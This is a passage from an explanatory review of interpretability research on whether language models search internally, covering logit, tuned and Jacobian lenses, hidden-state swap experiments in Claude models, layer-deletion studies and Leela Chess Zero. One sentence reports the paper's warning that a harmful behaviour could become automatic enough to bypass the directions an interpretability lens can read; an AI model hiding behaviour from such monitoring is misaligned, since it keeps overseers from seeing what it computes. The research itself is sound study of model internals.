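Later positions matter because much of what a network computes at one token is used at later tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review invited by Anthropic, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves information about him, including basketball, although the next word is "plays". A lens aimed at the next token is therefore unlikely to show "basketball" there. The reviewer points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the same position did only slightly better than the logit lens in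 Anthropic's tests, and attributes most of the full Jacobian lens's advantage to the later positions.

### What each lens shows

The differences are clearest when the answer depends on an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the output. One of Anthropic's prompts requires two steps, first identifying Mars and then giving its colour. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (on a scale where the network runs from 0 to 100) it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. In some layers "Mars" also appears in its list, but below words that fit the eventual output. The paper describes this as a tendency to "skip ahead".

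The researchers chose that prompt to illustrate the point, so they also made a quantitative comparison on six kinds of task:

- facts that take two steps to retrieve
- a concept associated with the text
- questions in several languages
- arithmetic with more than one operation
- rhymes in poetry
- misspelled words

Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared neither in the input nor as the predicted output, and they checked how high each lens ranked this concept at that lens's best layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six tasks. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations and larger on the rest. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

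This score rewards a lens for showing the right concept somewhere but does not penalise it for showing wrong ones elsewhere. It therefore doesn't measure how many of the words in a reading are spurious, and the reviewer expects the Jacobian lens to have many false positives. The Jacobian lens is also limited to single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Still, when the researchers changed the states along each lens's directions, the Jacobian lens's directions had the largest effects on the output, so its better score is probably not just an artefact of the measure.

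The order was reversed for agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens, which is trained to maximise this agreement, was best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. This is probably partly because it averages over effects on later tokens and leaves out the constant term that could represent which tokens are common.

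The same comparison gives reason to doubt the tuned lens's apparent success in early layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing its constant vector made its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage there came from that vector, which is the same for every input and so contains no information about the sentence. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the common words in early readings reflect what the states contain. Both findings may be right, since they concern different models, but the Claude result shows that a better fit in early layers is not by itself evidence of an early guess.

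### Why a trained lens skips ahead

A small example shows how the objectives lead to different readings. Suppose one coordinate of the middle state, m, is 1 when the network has identified Mars and 0 otherwise. This coordinate points in the direction of the token "Mars", and the later layers leave it unchanged. If m exceeds 0.5, those layers also add 3 in the direction of "red". For an input about Mars, the final logits are then 1 for "Mars" and 3 for "red".

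In the regression data, m = 1 always occurs with 3 units of "red" at the end, so the fitted map adds 3 units of "red" to the reading of the middle state. This makes "red" the top token before any layer has worked out the colour. Changing m from 1 to 1.01 leaves the later addition at exactly 3, and changing m from 0 to 0.01 leaves the addition at 0. The derivative for "red" is therefore zero, and the Jacobian lens gives "Mars".

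Training on KL divergence pushes a lens further towards the answer because it penalises the lens for showing intermediate concepts, which are what someone studying intermediate steps wants to see. Suppose the final distribution gives "Mars" almost no probability. A lens that gave "Mars" half its probability would have only half as much left for every other token, which would raise the divergence by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

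The reviewer similarly explains that regression gives the best guess about where the network will end up, including conclusions it has yet to draw, while an infinitesimal change is too small to set off further computation. This is right for features that are clearly on or off, but not in general. If m followed a bell curve instead, some inputs would fall at the threshold, where a tiny change in m switches "red" on, and averaging over all inputs would bring "red" into the Jacobian lens too. Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals the matrix from a regression with a constant term when the hidden states follow a multivariate normal distribution and determine the final state on their own. So the Jacobian lens avoids skipping ahead to later conclusions only to the extent that hidden states depart from that distribution, or that regression picks up correlations with other token positions,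 which the Jacobian holds fixed.

The middle layers look different depending on the lens, which matters for the argument about search. With the tuned lens, the model appears to make a guess early in the Mars example and keep it. The Jacobian lens shows a sequence of different concepts, in which "Mars" is not an early guess at "red". Nostalgebraist's suggestion that GPT mostly thinks in guesses about its output therefore does not fit this case well. But the sequence is a multi-step computation rather than a search, because nothing in the readings indicates that the model compared Mars with other planets.

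### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

An independent tester later reimplemented the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small and medium and found that it did worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and at the remaining layer the two differed by one rank. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43 throughout.

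The implementation was probably sound. Setting J_ℓ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched direct measurements of small changes. Increasing the sample from 30 text sequences to 150 gave much the same result, and the Anthropic researchers had found that as few as 10 prompts were enough for their model. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer.

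This main test measures next-token prediction, which is the wrong measure for the Anthropic paper's claim that the Jacobian lens reveals concepts the model is ready to use, such as "Mars". A lens that did so perfectly would often rank the next token low. The GPT-2 result agrees with Anthropic's own comparison, in which the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worst.

A second test comes closer. It measured how much probability each lens, at layer 9, gave to the tokens one to five places ahead, which should favour a lens built from effects on later positions. The Jacobian lens again did worse, by 8 to 9 nats in the small model. In the medium model, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the nearest token to about 7 for the furthest. This counts against reading the Jacobian lens simply as a forecast of upcoming words. However, log probability also depends on how confident a distribution is, and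 the Jacobian lens is uncalibrated. Also, most of the tokens that follow are not intermediate concepts.

A fair test would use problems with a known intermediate step, and GPT-2 small may solve too few of those to run one. The logit lens is also unusually good on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct. The reviewer's team ran a more relevant replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with new datasets for Anthropic's tasks. The multilingual and misspelling results replicated. The associations task scored poorly, but the reviewer counts it as a success because relevant words ranked high on inspection. The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. The evidence that the Jacobian lens works outside Anthropic's models is therefore promising but incomplete.

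### Accuracy that rises with depth

Belrose and colleagues present the tuned lens's steady improvement from layer to layer as support for iterative refinement. A forum commenter objected that any feed-forward network would show the same pattern. An image classifier might detect lines in its first layers, then curves, circles, eyes and finally faces. It is easier to predict "person" from faces than from lines, so a probe fitted to each layer would improve with depth, even though the early layers contain no guess about the label.

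The objection also applies to a network that searches. Suppose the road network from earlier, which scores roads A, B and C one layer at a time, gives each road a random score between 0 and 1, and the trained lens makes the best possible forecast of the winner from the scores computed so far. Before the first layer, each road has a one in three chance of winning, and the average KL divergence from the final answer is 1.10 nats. It falls to 0.87 after the first score, to 0.50 after the second and to zero after the third. The lens's forecast improves smoothly at every step, even though the network evaluates every alternative before it chooses one.

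The commenter argued that showing refinement would require the same lens to work at every layer, because otherwise the layers would not share one representation of the prediction. Belrose and colleagues ran a version of this test on Pythia 12B by applying the lens trained for one layer to the states of another and measuring how much its loss increased. The increase was small for neighbouring layers and tended to grow with the distance between layers. The commenter found this suggestive but not compelling. Another participant replied that the residual connections might explain the result, since they carry most of a state forward unchanged.

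That alternative is plausible. If the states at layers 10 and 12 are nearly the same vector, almost any classifier will transfer between them, whether it reads a prediction or the part of speech of the current word. A lens that gets most of its accuracy from its constant vector, as in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, will also transfer well to any other layer that lacks a usable prediction. It is unclear whether this happened in Pythia, because the transfer test did not separate the effect of the constant from that of the matrix.

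The logit lens meets the commenter's condition better than the tuned lens does, because it applies the same map at every layer. In the upper half of GPT-2, where the logit lens works well, successive layers improve a prediction in a shared format. In GPT-Neo, the logit lens fails until near the final layer. The tuned lens works there, but that shows only that each layer contains enough information to predict the output, so the evidence for refinement is weaker than in models that need no fitted map.

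### How much a linear map recovers

Recent work has made it practical to measure recovery in large models. A full matrix for every layer takes too much memory and compute as models grow, so Pettyjohn and colleagues restrict each map to the identity plus a rank-64 correction, which depends on only 64 directions of the state. When computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, they use a selection of tokens. This let them train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of attention and MLPs. On LLaMA-3.1-405B they ran eight training steps, which shows that the procedure works at that size but does not yet give a usable lens. The Jacobian lens requires no training, and the reviewer's team computed one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

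Pettyjohn and colleagues report divergences for GPT-2 small that give a rough profile by depth. The last column converts each divergence into the ratio of the lens's probability for a token to the final output's probability for it, averaged geometrically with the final output's probabilities as weights. The middle row follows from their averages for the whole network and for its two ends.

| Layers of GPT-2 small | Average KL from the final output, in nats | Relative probability |
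|---|---|---|
| First four | 1.02 | 36% |
| Next seven | 0.44 | 64% |
| Last | 0.04 | 96% |

Many different maps fit almost equally well. When Pettyjohn and colleagues trained an unrestricted matrix and then cut its correction down to rank 64, the last layer's divergence rose by 54 percent. When they trained a correction at rank 64 from the start, the divergence was within 7 percent of the unrestricted matrix's. The second correction was evidently a different solution, so the entries of a fitted matrix are a poor guide to what the skipped layers do.

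Linear maps fitted to early layers recover the model's top token less often in newer models than in GPT-2. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The lens's top token matched the model's final choice at about 20 percent of positions after the first layer, and at about 35 percent by the end of the first fifth of the network. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last fifth. A constant vector could not produce 20 percent, but knowing which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", might account for much of it.

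Recovery becomes almost complete near the output. Yom Din and colleagues let a 24-layer GPT-2 stop at whichever layer gave a confident enough reading. To match the full model's top token 95 percent of the time, it still had to run most of its layers, an average of 20.7 with the regression matrices and 22.6 with the logit lens.

Lombardo and colleagues describe what happens in between in terms that sound like search. In their account, the first fifth of the layers sets up a group of candidate tokens, the next three fifths narrow it down, and the last fifth puts the winner in the format the unembedding matrix requires. In deeper models, the middle phase takes up most of the extra layers. Their evidence is the changing geometry of the fitted maps and the rising rate of correct top tokens. But a network could narrow down candidates just by gathering more context. To count as search, it would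 have to compute what follows from each candidate, and these measurements don't show whether it does.

All these figures are averages over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so a model that searched at one position in fifty would hardly change them. Belrose and colleagues found some evidence that models settle on answers to harder questions in later layers. For multiple-choice questions from eleven tasks, they counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing. Questions that the model had taken longer to learn during training tended to need more layers, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. The extra layers could be comparing answers or retrieving less familiar facts, and a lens trained to predict the model's final output would improve over those layers in either case.

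## Changing hidden states to see what the model uses

A quantity can be easy to read from a hidden state even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses it, experimenters intervene by changing the hidden state during a forward pass, letting the remaining layers run as usual and checking whether the output changes. Anthropic's short research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the words that a lens finds in the middle layers were like this, replacing one would not change the model's answer.

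### From spider to ant

The main experiments are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the lens assigns a vector to every token in the vocabulary. Adding that vector to a hidden state makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers.

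The researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". At every token position, across a range of layers, they calculated how much of each vector the hidden state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state alone. In symbols, with V as the matrix whose two columns are the vectors:

c = V⁺ · h

h_new = h + V · (σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two amounts, c, that come closest to reproducing the state from the two vectors. The function σ swaps the two amounts.

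Suppose hidden states have three dimensions, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (2.3, 0.4, 7). This state contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", since 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Exchanging the amounts gives (1.7, 1.6, 7). The last entry, which stands for everything else in the state, doesn't change. Finding the amounts requires the pseudoinverse because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of the state with the "ant" vector would give 1.7 units of "ant" instead of 0.5, because 1.2 of the 1.7 comes from "spider".

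After the swap, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changes from "8" to "6". The later layers therefore use the animal represented in the hidden state to retrieve the number of legs. This is a two-step computation with one stored intermediate result. The experiment provides no evidence that the model evaluated and rejected other animals.

### Facts that take two steps

The researchers repeated the swap on 50 factual prompts that each involved an unspoken intermediate, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a trial as a success if the replacement's answer became the most probable output. This happened in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

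A swap could succeed even if the model did not work in two steps. If the vector for "ant" already contained some of the vector for "6", the swap would insert the answer directly. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers similar explanations in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. His example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital city, then add the two to get Paris without identifying France. Or the vectors for France and Paris might be similar, so that replacing one partly replaces the other.

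The Anthropic researchers tested whether the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained the answer. If so, swapping the answers themselves, such as "8" for "6", should take effect at the same depth as swapping the intermediates. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both of his alternatives. He calls the evidence that models store intermediate results in some shared space overwhelming, though he already expected such a space to exist and isn't convinced of all the more detailed claims about it.

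The replication by Nanda's own team supports the two-step account less well. On Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts this smaller model could handle were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are linearly related. That is plausible, but the timing result, which is the best evidence for two separate steps, so far comes only from Anthropic's models.

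Another experiment tested how much of the stored intermediate the lens captures. For 90 two-step prompts, the Anthropic researchers estimated the direction for each intermediate without the lens, by averaging hidden states over other prompts that implied the same concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the lens part at its original value.

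For these questions, the small part of the state that lines up with the vocabulary has most of the effect on the answer. This supports only half of the forum commenter's intuition about readable layers, because the readable content does affect the answer, but "spider" was never a guess at the next word.

The swaps also provide evidence about whether the English word "flower", which Wendler and colleagues saw in Llama-2's middle layers, was a step towards the Chinese answer or a by-product. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" before the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model gave the Chinese word for "long". The later layers therefore used the English-aligned part of the state in this example. But this is one example from a different model, so it doesn't settle what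 happened in Llama-2.

### Arithmetic in the right order

A longer calculation shows successive steps most clearly. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. It has to compute 21 and then 42 first. On the paper's depth scale from 0 to 100, all three numbers are absent from the lens readings for roughly the first third, then rise in the rankings together. They separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. About eight layers later 42 follows, and 49 comes first only in the final layers.

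From the lens readings alone, the joint rise might look like three candidate answers competing. To check the order, the researchers changed each number using the difference between the average hidden states for two values, a vector that did not come from the lens. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda found this agreement between the lens and the replacements particularly persuasive. He notes that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the boundaries between the steps may be less sharp than they look.

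Coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5, with the same prompt, show that later layers process each intermediate differently.

| Replaced in the hidden states | Answer this implies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 by 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 by 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" by "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

In each case, the implied answer went from a negligible probability to being the most likely output. The same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which intermediate it replaced. If the model had merely held 63 as a draft of its answer, it would have tended to output "63" both times.

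But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition probably happened outside the directions that the lens finds. Swaps of small numbers also failed in another test, which applied the same swap to several questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Swapping countries produced the intended answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words never did. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or its working representation of them may not match the vectors for the number tokens.

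The arithmetic result is good evidence against the idea that every layer revises a guess at the next token, but it isn't evidence of search. The lens sometimes shows near misses alongside the right value, such as 26 and 29 alongside 21, but nothing indicates that the model tests them and picks the one that fits. Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic readings in Qwen.

### Experiments with more than one option

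Some of the experiments involve an explicit choice. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each of fourteen categories, they compared how the lens and the model's output ranked ten possible answers. The lens ranking just before the model named its item closely matched the output ranking. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the hidden states made the model report that it had been thinking of rugby.

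Each number measures only how strongly the hidden state promotes a word as the output. The result shows several candidates, a number for each and a selection, but this is not search in the sense used here, because that involves consequences, and naming rugby instead of soccer has few.

A second experiment tested something closer to a decision. The prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch and to reply with a single character. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these words between the two versions reversed the model's answer both times. Nanda sees no good reason for a full stop to carry this information if the model is only predicting the next token,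 and says he has no real alternative hypothesis.

The prompt named both strategies, but only the suitable one appeared strongly in the lens. If the model compared the two, it had already finished or did so outside the directions the lens can read. It could equally have applied a fixed rule that happiness means repeating, without comparing anything. The experiment therefore shows that the model stores a decision and acts on it, but not how the model reached that decision.

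Competition between two contents is easier to observe when the input is ambiguous. The researchers replaced a country's name in an ordinary sentence with a weighted mixture of the vectors for two countries. They gradually shifted the mixture from one country to the other, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the hidden state changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at some threshold. Even at the most ambiguous mixture, most individual runs ended up close to one of the two countries.

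The later layers can therefore take a blend of two possibilities and clearly select one within a single forward pass. A search would need such a selection step, but here the selection seems to depend on which country is stronger in the blend and perhaps on which suits the sentence. The experiment does not show the model evaluating what either would lead to.

In another test, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower without naming France. The model had to name either the country described or a different one, depending on the instruction. Across 63 items of this kind, removing the implied concept's vector between layers 38 and 54 barely affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when told to avoid it. Removing the vector between layers 75 and 92 instead made the model less likely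 to say the word under either instruction.

The word "France" is readable in both bands of layers, but in the earlier band it helps the model avoid saying "France", while in the later band it pushes the model towards saying it. A readable word in the earlier layers is therefore not necessarily a draft of the output. Rejecting a known wrong answer partly resembles search, because the model excludes a candidate that fails a criterion. But the model could do this by suppressing one word and outputting the next most likely country, without assessing any other country.

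### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a natural test of look-ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

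To see whether it did, the researchers used features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations and that each respond to something recognisable. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the sound that the line had to rhyme with helped activate both. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although the word does not rhyme. The same changes had little effect at other positions, so the model seems to store its plan at the line break.

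This meets the definition of look-ahead, since the model represents a later word and uses it to choose the earlier ones. It is also stronger evidence of search than the "spider" example, because two candidates are present at once and the model uses the second when the first is removed. Each candidate has a strength, which might serve as a score. But "rabbit" could be stronger because the first line mentions a carrot, and the sound of that line would favour both words. The study does not show the model working out a line for each word and comparing the two. The model appears to settle on a word first and then write a line to suit it.

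The 2026 paper tested a similar couplet with the lens vectors. Given "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "light" and the word before it changed from "coming" to "morning".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is more important than the appearance of "light". The researchers applied the swap at every token position, so it could have produced "light" at the end of the line even if the model had no plan. The swap did not insert "morning", so that change is harder to explain without a plan. Nanda concludes that the model represents the word that should end the line and also computes which word would most naturally come before it. A simple association may be enough for this, since "morning light" is a common phrase.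 That would still be a modest form of look-ahead, in which a target word influences the word before it. The experiment does not show that the model considers a second candidate or scores candidates.

Nanda is more cautious about experiments in which the model writes a long text after an intervention. The added direction may only make the model say or avoid a certain word, and the rest of the text may then follow from that change. This objection applies less to the couplet, where the effect appears at the next word. A bigger concern is that Nanda's team could not replicate the poetry result in Qwen.

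While studying verse in the same model, the team found that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" after an unexpected line break, followed by words such as "poem". The tokens also appeared with crossword clues and puns. When the team subtracted these tokens' vectors from the hidden states, the model was more likely to miss a pun or to continue a poem without rhyming. The results are preliminary. The team selected the prompts by hand and used two for each kind of task, and removing the vectors without pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. If the results hold up, they suggest that some readable words refer to something the model is doing, such as working out what kind of text it has been given, rather than being facts or upcoming words.

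### What the model can do without these directions

Swaps change only one concept at a time, so the Anthropic researchers also tested what the readable directions contribute overall. They removed the ten lens vectors most strongly present at each token position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most probable next tokens, so that the procedure would not directly prevent the model from saying its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero.

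They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But the modified model did much worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. At most positions in ordinary text, the removal disturbed the next-token prediction far less than it did on the two-step questions.

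The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. However, most of the tasks on which performance held up also ask the model to pick from given options or copy from a text, while most of those on which it fell ask the model to produce new words. The exemption covered only the immediate next token, so the procedure may also have damaged words that the model needed later in a long answer. On school mathematics problems, which provide a better comparison, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Writing out the reasoning requires more new words, so damage to word production cannot explain the difference. The written steps probably replaced intermediate results that the model would otherwise have held in its hidden states.

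Two experiments support the division more clearly because they keep the text the same and change only the task. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at the positions of the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it kept writing fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. "Spanish" was readable in all these cases, so a readable word can influence the model's output on one task but not on another.

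The other experiment used text in lines of roughly equal length. The model has to keep track of a line's length to break it in the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had. In one example, changing the forties to the sixties in the hidden states changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the model was asked which letter the number began with, the same change turned "F" into "S". The model had evidently made the count available in readable form because the question required a further step.

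In the line-break case, the model computed a number and used it to choose its output, while the lens showed no sign of that number. This matters for any claim that a network does not search, because a comparison of alternatives that training had made routine might be just as invisible. The paper likewise warns that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the directions the lens can read.

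The readable directions also appear to hold only a limited number of things at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at any comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words of the list appeared after the model had read only the first few. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) argue that such a set is better understood as a single state of mind than as dozens of separate contents.

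If their view is right, a model could search in readable form over only a few unrelated options per token position, although attention could still combine options held at different positions. Finding many related words in a reading would also not be enough to show that each is a candidate, since a cluster of animal names may represent animals in general.

Dehaene and colleagues speak of a "covert deliberation space", partly because the lens reveals assessments that don't appear in the model's output, such as "fake" and "fraud" when the input contains fabricated search results. Those words show that the model evaluated its input, but not that it compared several possible responses.

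### Deleting and reordering layers

The arithmetic example depends on the layers running in order. Experiments that remove or rearrange layers suggest that their order matters surprisingly little on ordinary text.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers from language models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while changes to the middle layers did much less. We would expect this if each middle layer slightly improved a shared result and the others could largely make up for its absence.

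Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The model first combines pieces of words, then builds up features of the text, then forms predictions of the next token, and finally sharpens them. Only the last two stages deal directly with the output, so they did not conclude that every layer refines a prediction. The second stage could include steps such as identifying a spider, and the model could also refine those features gradually.

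Swapping two neighbouring layers is also a weak test of whether the order of layers matters, because each layer moves by only one place. In the arithmetic example, 21 and 42 take effect about eight percent of the network's depth apart, which would be four layers in a 50-layer network, so 21 would still come before 42 after a swap.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, also published in 2024, Sun, Pickett and colleagues made more drastic changes to Llama 2 and BERT. They skipped many middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or ran them in parallel and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually, which suggests that the middle layers share a common format. But it declined more on mathematics and reasoning than on tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of a sentence. Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single one did the most harm, so the layers are evidently not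 interchangeable refinement steps.

Experiments on newer open models gave similar results. In 2025, Csordás, Manning and Potts analysed Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They found that layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first, and that skipping these later layers affects what the model computes for later tokens much less. They also found no evidence that the models use more of their depth to combine results when a question needs more steps. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

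This counts against long internal searches, which would need many layers to build on one another. The implications for short searches are less clear, because a model can compute 21 and then 42 in fixed places without using extra layers when a problem is longer. The arithmetic result also comes from Claude, and models may differ in how much they can do in a single forward pass.

Averages in deletion experiments can also hide rare but important steps. Anthropic's removal of the readable directions had little effect on ordinary text, but the model could hardly answer a two-step question without them. A layer that seems redundant on most tokens could likewise be essential on a few. And when a model copes without a layer, the other layers may be compensating for work that the layer normally does.

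### Readable steps that are not drafts

The interventions show that at least some hidden-state content that can be read as words is not an early guess at the next word. The model uses "spider" to reach a number and adds another number to "42", while "France" helps it avoid outputting "France".

Nanda suggests that this happens because many parts of a network may need to use the same concept, so it makes sense for them to read and write it in one consistent direction, much as programmers agree on an interface. Since the model sometimes has to output the word for the concept, that direction is likely to line up at least partly with the word's row in the unembedding matrix. He considers this natural but not inevitable, and expects that a concept produced by only one part of the network and used by only one other may not follow the shared format.

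This explanation weakens the argument against search. A network that searched would also benefit from a shared format for its candidates and their consequences, so its middle layers could be nearly as readable as those of a network that didn't search. With the invented figures used earlier, finding readable layers lowered the probability of search from 50 to 40 percent. If 85 percent of searching networks had readable layers, rather than 60 percent, the probability would fall only to about 49 percent.

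The lens is also poorly suited to detecting search. A reading is a list of words, and the Anthropic researchers point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these are connected. To recognise a search, an observer would need to know which score belongs to which candidate. Nanda similarly distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that produces them, and he says the Jacobian lens clearly does the former.

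An intervention could avoid this problem by changing the score without changing the candidate. In the couplet about the carrot, the experimenter would have to leave "rabbit" in place, lower the model's score for the line that "rabbit" leads to, and see whether the model switched to "habit". The published experiments remove or replace the candidate itself, which would change the result whether or not the model had evaluated anything.

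## Game-playing networks that look ahead

Chess allows researchers to come close to keeping a candidate move the same while changing only what it leads to, an experiment that is missing for the rhyming couplets. A move's value often depends on what happens two or three moves later. An experimenter can alter the board so that the later part fails, then use a chess engine to check which move is right.

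### A move from one forward pass

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs the network on each new position it reaches. The network's policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues switched off the tree search and studied the policy head's choice after a single forward pass. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller version of the network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

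The network is a transformer with 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) and 24 attention heads in each. The 64 squares of the board take the place of tokens, so each square has its own hidden state, and every square can attend to every other. After the last layer, small MLPs turn each square's state into two vectors, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as its end. Leaving aside pawn promotions, the logit of a move from square a to square b is

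logit(a → b) = s(h_a) · t(h_b)

where s and t are the two MLPs. The network then discards the illegal moves and applies softmax to the rest.

Because s and t are nonlinear, turning even Leela's final hidden states into a prediction takes more than a linear transformation. Under the formula, a move's logit depends only on the final states of its two squares. Information computed at any other square must reach one of those two through attention to affect the logit.

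Leela's training encourages the network to look ahead. It learns to predict how often a tree search visited each move, so it does well if it can reproduce in one pass the results of a search that ran the network many times. Language models trained to predict ordinary text have no such target.

### Interventions on the squares of future moves

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. To find positions that simple pattern recognition would get wrong, they dropped every puzzle in which a much weaker network (390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million) gave any of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10 percent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 percent, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500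 puzzles remained.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, as they do here, often because the first move sacrifices a piece.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly changed the weak network's output, so that the altered detail would matter mainly to a deeper analysis. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced the hidden state of one square, at one layer, with its state from the altered board.

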